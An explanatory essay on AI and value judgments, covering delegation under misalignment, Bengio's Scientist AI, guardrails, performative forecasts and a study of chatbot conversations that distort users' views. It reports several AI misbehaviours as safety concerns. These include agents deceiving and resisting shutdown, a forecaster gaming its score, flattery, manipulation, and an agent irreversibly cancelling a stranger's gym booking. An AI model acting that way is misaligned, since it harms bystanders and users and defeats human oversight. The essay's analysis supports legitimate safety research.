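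The paradox may not arise often. If three judges answered both questions by tossing coins, it would happen in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. Real judges don't vote at random, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes the paradox's practical importance as unclear. But an office that used panels of officials or AI agents to decide a million claims a year would meet it regularly. For example, a claimant might be paid only if the panel found both that she had applied for enough jobs and that she had a good reason to refuse the night shift. A programmer who chose how to combine the votes would then decide some of those claims, probably without thinking of this as a value judgment.

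### Choosing the weights

An official working alone can avoid the doctrinal paradox but still has to decide how much each part of the answer matters. Suppose AI systems score two transit designs out of 10 for speed and for how well they serve people without cars. Design A gets 9 and 4, and design B gets 6 and 8. The official multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Weights (speed / service) | Design A | Design B |
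|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A wins with the first pair of weights and B with the second, although nobody has changed a score. The designs tie when speed has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Better measurements of speed wouldn't help the official decide whether speed deserves more weight than that.

The AI could still do a lot without setting the weights. If a third design scored 5 and 3, the AI could discard it, because both A and B are better on each criterion. It could also tell the official that the ranking changes when speed gets 57 per cent of the weight, so she would only have to decide whether speed should get more or less than that. This is a good case for the strong claim, provided someone with authority also chose the criteria and the scales. If the AI marked service more harshly and gave B a 5 instead of an 8, A would win with either pair of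 weights.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the best balance of cost, speed, quality and privacy depends on the delegator's preferences. But in their system an agent can also delegate to other agents, and could adjust this balance many times during the work. A person would have to set the limits beforehand or let the agent decide how much weight to give each factor.

### Delegating despite different values

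These methods all take a lot of work, and keeping AI away from value judgments may be unnecessary. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs. For example, an investor might hire an adviser who wants higher fees than the investor would like to pay if the adviser's skill is worth more than the fees.

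Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation, in which a person would let an agent make any decision at all, requires nearly perfect alignment. Their argument depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options it has. Even if she and the agent have the same values, she must defer completely to its expectations. If it expects an investment to earn at least £1,000, learning this must lead her to expect at least £1,000 too. If their values may differ, then once she knows what the agent believes and wants, she must share its preferences between possible actions.

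Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. The person only has to expect better results, by her own values, than she would get by deciding herself. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may receive any of three boxes and can open it or leave it. Each box is equally likely to contain any of the amounts listed for it:

- −6, 3 or 9
- −8, −4 or 12
- −10, 2 or 3

Alice knows these amounts but not which one is inside. The third box has a negative average, so she leaves it closed. The others average 2 and 0, so over all three boxes she expects about 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but may also receive a box containing 1, 2, 3 or 4, or one that always contains 5. With five equally likely boxes, he expects 1.9. The paper's scoring method, which also penalises missed gains, ranks Bob above Alice too. If Bob charged a fee of 1, he and Alice would disagree about the fee,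 but she would still do better by hiring him.

Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because the agent may have harmful options that the person lacks, such as sophisticated ways to manipulate people. The person has to estimate the agent's accuracy, values and reach before she delegates. She can learn from experience in low-stakes work, but this is much less useful when one bad decision could be disastrous. The model also assumes that the person and the agent have consistent preferences and maximise expected value, which the paper acknowledges is rarely true of people or AI systems.

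Suppose a benefits office finds that its officials wrongly decide 120 of every 1,000 disputes about reasonable efforts, while an AI system wrongly decides 70. The AI makes 30 of its mistakes because it gives childcare too little weight. If all mistakes are equally bad, Herrmann and colleagues' approach favours the AI, despite its different values. This is a strong argument for using the AI if the alternative is hurried officials who make more mistakes.

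But the office could count the mistakes only because people with authority had already judged a sample of cases. It also had to decide that all mistakes were equally bad, even though 30 of the AI's mistakes affected parents with young children. Here officials judge whether the system is good enough overall, much as Bavaria has people check a program instead of each file. The office could defend that choice to the public, but it could no longer tell the mother that a human had decided whether her efforts were reasonable.

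## AI that only answers factual questions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that has no values to impose. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without choosing goals or recommending actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it the Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. They mainly worry that AI agents could pursue goals nobody gave them, deceive people and resist being switched off, but their design is also an unusually thorough attempt to confine AI to calculation. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build it, bases the design on scientific theories, which describe the world without prescribing how it ought to be.

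### Theories, probabilities and hearsay

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by probability. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* calls similar parts a generator and an estimator.

In the benefit claim, the world model might give a 60 per cent chance that the brother's £40 was for petrol, 30 per cent that it was a gift, and 10 per cent that it was pay for driving him. Suppose the office asks how likely he is to send money next fortnight, when he will be on holiday and won't need a lift. If the chance is 70 per cent on the gift theory and 5 per cent on the other two, the answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 25 per cent. The system should be less overconfident because it uses all three theories, weighted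 by their probability, instead of choosing one.

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they can pick up people's mistakes and perhaps their motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting most of the training data as records of who said what. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be entered as facts rather than as claims. With a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, for example, the system would treat it as a fact that the page makes this claim, and would separately estimate whether the claim is true. It should give the claim a probability close to zero, because it conflicts with so much other evidence. Likewise, the system would treat it as a fact that the brother said the money was for petrol,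 but could still consider that he might be protecting his sister.

### Why it should have no goals

The 2025 paper argues that an AI system needs three things to become dangerous in the way its authors fear: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would still be intelligent, but its outputs would be limited to probabilities, which restricts how it can affect the world, and its training is designed to prevent it from having goals.

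Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can encourage flattery. Training a forecaster on whether its published forecasts come true carries a similar danger, because the forecaster could improve its score by making the world more predictable. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and its score would depend only on how well its probabilities fit the evidence. Developers could not reward or select a version of the system based on the later effects of its answers. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for it to carry out a plan.

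The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous system is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among untrained systems with similar training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues think *R* is tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a system that supervises a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If each mistake occurred in 1 per cent of systems, independently of the others, only one system in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. But a system with a hidden goal would not make its mistakes independently. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers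 call the figures illustrative, but they also accept that nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice.

LawZero is still some way from a finished system. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve, but doesn't supply the algorithm. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and was seeking money from the Canadian government. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a book promoting Canadian ideas.

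The Scientist AI project's immediate goal is a guardrail that checks another AI system's proposed actions and can block them. The 2025 plan was to build early guardrails by adapting existing language models, and to train a Scientist AI from scratch later. The early guardrails could therefore inherit the human-like tendencies that the full design tries to avoid.

### A guardrail for a gym booking

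In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) retell an Australian case that shows what a guardrail would have to do. A man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the waitlist. The man told it to reverse this, but it couldn't.

With a guardrail, the agent would have to submit the cancellation for review before carrying it out. The guardrail would estimate the probability that the cancellation would violate its safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation. If that probability was above a set limit, the guardrail would block the cancellation. It could also refer the decision to a person.

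If the safety rule forbids taking something from another person without permission, the probability of a violation is close to 100 per cent and the guardrail blocks the cancellation. If the rule forbids only serious injury or financial loss, the probability is close to zero, so the guardrail allows the cancellation and the stranger loses the place. Even though the guardrail can predict exactly what will happen to the queue, whether it blocks the cancellation depends on what somebody decided to count as harm.

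### Who chooses the harm, the limit and the questions

Bengio's team is open about the value judgments that remain. The 2026 paper calls the definition of harm "a normative decision" that "should be human-made", and says the designer must also set the limit on the total risk. Lu and Bengio add that humans should define the system's goals and decide which actions need human approval. This is a good answer to the charge that the team disguises values as probabilities. The machine reports a probability and somebody else decides what to do about it, as in Jeffrey's proposal for scientists.

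But if a company sold benefits offices a guardrail with a built-in definition of harm, the company's engineers would be setting policy for all those offices.

An office that wrote its own rule could still leave much of the decision to the machine. Suppose the rule requires the guardrail to block any benefit cut with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing "serious hardship to a child". For one proposed cut, the guardrail estimates a 1 per cent chance that the child will go hungry and a 12 per cent chance that the mother will take night work and leave the child with a neighbour. It blocks the cut only if the second outcome counts as serious hardship under some meaning it rates as plausible. Considering several meanings makes the guardrail more cautious, which is sensible when the possible harm is a catastrophe. But the machine, not an official, has to work out which meanings are plausible.

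The formula for measuring risk also contains a value choice. When the system checks one of its own answers before releasing it, the 2026 paper uses

*increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)*,

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the limit is 1. An answer that raises the chance of a poisoning from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 scores 2.3, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance of the same poisoning from 2 to 3 per cent scores only 0.42, so the system releases it, although it adds about 110 times as much risk. A tenfold jump in a rare danger may well deserve attention, but someone who wanted to prevent as many poisonings as possible would make the opposite choice.

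Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each scored 0.05 and the scores were additive, the odds of harm would rise almost 150-fold, even though no single answer came near the limit. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the total risk, but leaves it to developers to show how the individual risks combine.

The formula compares releasing an answer with saying nothing, so it assumes saying nothing is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues accept that other situations need separate analysis. A benefits office has no obviously safe option, because blocking a payment may leave a child hungry and blocking a cut may waste public money. Someone has to decide what happens to the claimant when the guardrail stops the agent.

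People also have to choose the questions. The guardrail estimates only the harms it is asked about, and only for the actions the agent proposes. If the gym agent never suggested phoning to ask about extra places, the guardrail wouldn't suggest it either. The agent could therefore determine which options its user heard about, even if the guardrail approved every step it took.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

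Even a purely factual answer can affect the world. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5 per cent, savers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90 per cent. Both forecasts are correct once published. Researchers call this performative prediction, and the 2026 paper requires a published probability *q* to satisfy

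*q = probability of the event, given that the system publishes q*.

The bank example has two solutions, but some problems have none. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, which cuts the real chance to 10 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, they all use the bridge and the real chance is 80 per cent, so no forecast can be right. The system could publish the closest number, 50 per cent, but it would still be 30 points too low.

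When there are several solutions, the 2026 paper leaves the choice to ordinary software around the predictor, using explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion, preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely, works well for the bank, where nearly everyone would choose 5 per cent. But suppose a forecast that a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning would attract enough donors and volunteers to make it accurate, while a forecast of 30 per cent would drive away enough of them to make that accurate too. Choosing the less harmful forecast would then mean deciding who ought to win. The 2025 paper suggests withholding predictions that would influence elections.

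It also draws on the counterfactual oracle, a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. The system would answer as if nobody would ever see its answer, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. The bank forecast would then have one solution, perhaps 8 per cent, and the system couldn't use its answer to steer events.

But somebody does read the answer. If an 8 per cent estimate alarmed savers, publishing it might raise the real chance of failure to 40 per cent, and a regulator needs to know that. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate the effects of revealing the first copy's answer. This solves much of the factual problem, but a person still has to decide which effects are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the system's probabilities may become meaningless if the imagined situation contradicts information the system has.

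### Which questions are factual?

Before a system can answer only factual questions, somebody has to separate them from other questions. The 2026 paper uses "Red is the best color" as an example of a sentence that looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference. The system would record it as something a particular person said or prefers. It would treat "torture is wrong" the same way, since people can agree that somebody said it even if they disagree about whether moral claims can be true. The paper takes no position on that disagreement and doesn't claim that the system would discover moral truths.

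Many ordinary words are harder to sort because they combine a fact with a standard. Lu and Bengio give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. They would record that the company said so and let the system assess whether the product is safe. But suppose the product is a ladder that injures one user in 50,000 each year. The system can estimate the injury rate, but whether that rate makes the ladder safe depends on how much risk people should accept when using one. To give a probability that the ladder "is safe", the system needs a standard of acceptable risk, which it probably takes from how people in its data use the word.

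The office in the benefit claim could try to avoid the problem by asking how likely a tribunal would be to call the mother's efforts reasonable. This is a factual question, and a tribunal's ruling could show whether the forecast was right. But if the office stopped her money whenever the answer was below 50 per cent, it would use a prediction of other people's value judgments in place of its own. If past tribunals had given childcare too little weight, even a perfectly accurate forecast would repeat that mistake.

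### Sorting real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had to draw a similar line when they studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where some of them work. With an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, they looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's view of reality by describing a forest with endangered species as degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them to put economic needs before the environment. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their real position.

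Severe problems were rare. The most common, potential distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the chatbot called a person in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, users seemed to send messages exactly as the chatbot had written them, and some later regretted it.

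This sorting is difficult because calling a partner "abusive" both makes a claim about what the partner did and condemns it. If the user left out half the story, a chatbot that uses the word may be reinforcing a false belief. Even if the story is complete, the chatbot may be making a moral judgment that the user ought to make.

Sharma and colleagues count a value judgment as distorted when it doesn't reflect the person's own values. Advice that pushes one user away from their values could therefore help another act on theirs, and asking for advice, or even deferring to it, isn't necessarily a problem. Because a conversation often doesn't reveal what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, and their rates don't show how many people it affected.

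In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than usual. This supports Bengio's decision not to train the Scientist AI on people's approval. It may also mean that many people want a chatbot to make value judgments for them, and they could find ways to get those judgments from a system that answers only factual questions. For example, a woman who can't ask it whether to leave her husband could ask how likely she is to be happier if she does.

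### Predicting how a life will turn out

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that such predictions can make the value of a future look more settled than it is. Ji draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who points out that some experiences change what a person cares about. People can't fully judge beforehand whether to have such an experience, because they don't yet know what they will care about afterward. Ji says a probability can make this look like ordinary uncertainty that a better forecast would resolve.

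Suppose a woman asks whether she should have a child, and the system replies that there is a 72 per cent chance she will be glad in ten years if she does. Even if that is accurate, there might also be a 70 per cent chance that she will be glad if she doesn't. Having a child could change her so much that the two figures reflect different standards of a good life. She can't work out which standard to use now by comparing them, and whoever chose to predict whether she would be "glad in ten years" has already made part of that value judgment.

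The figures can still help her. She would probably want to know if 60 per cent of people in her position regretted their choice, and people have always asked friends and relatives how similar decisions turned out. Ji accepts that predictions help with ordinary decisions. Ji's argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure how often people mistake a forecast for an answer about what to do. One remedy Ji proposes is "existential honesty", which means that AI systems should acknowledge the limits of prediction. The system could give the woman both figures and explain that they describe how she might feel after a choice that could change what she wants.
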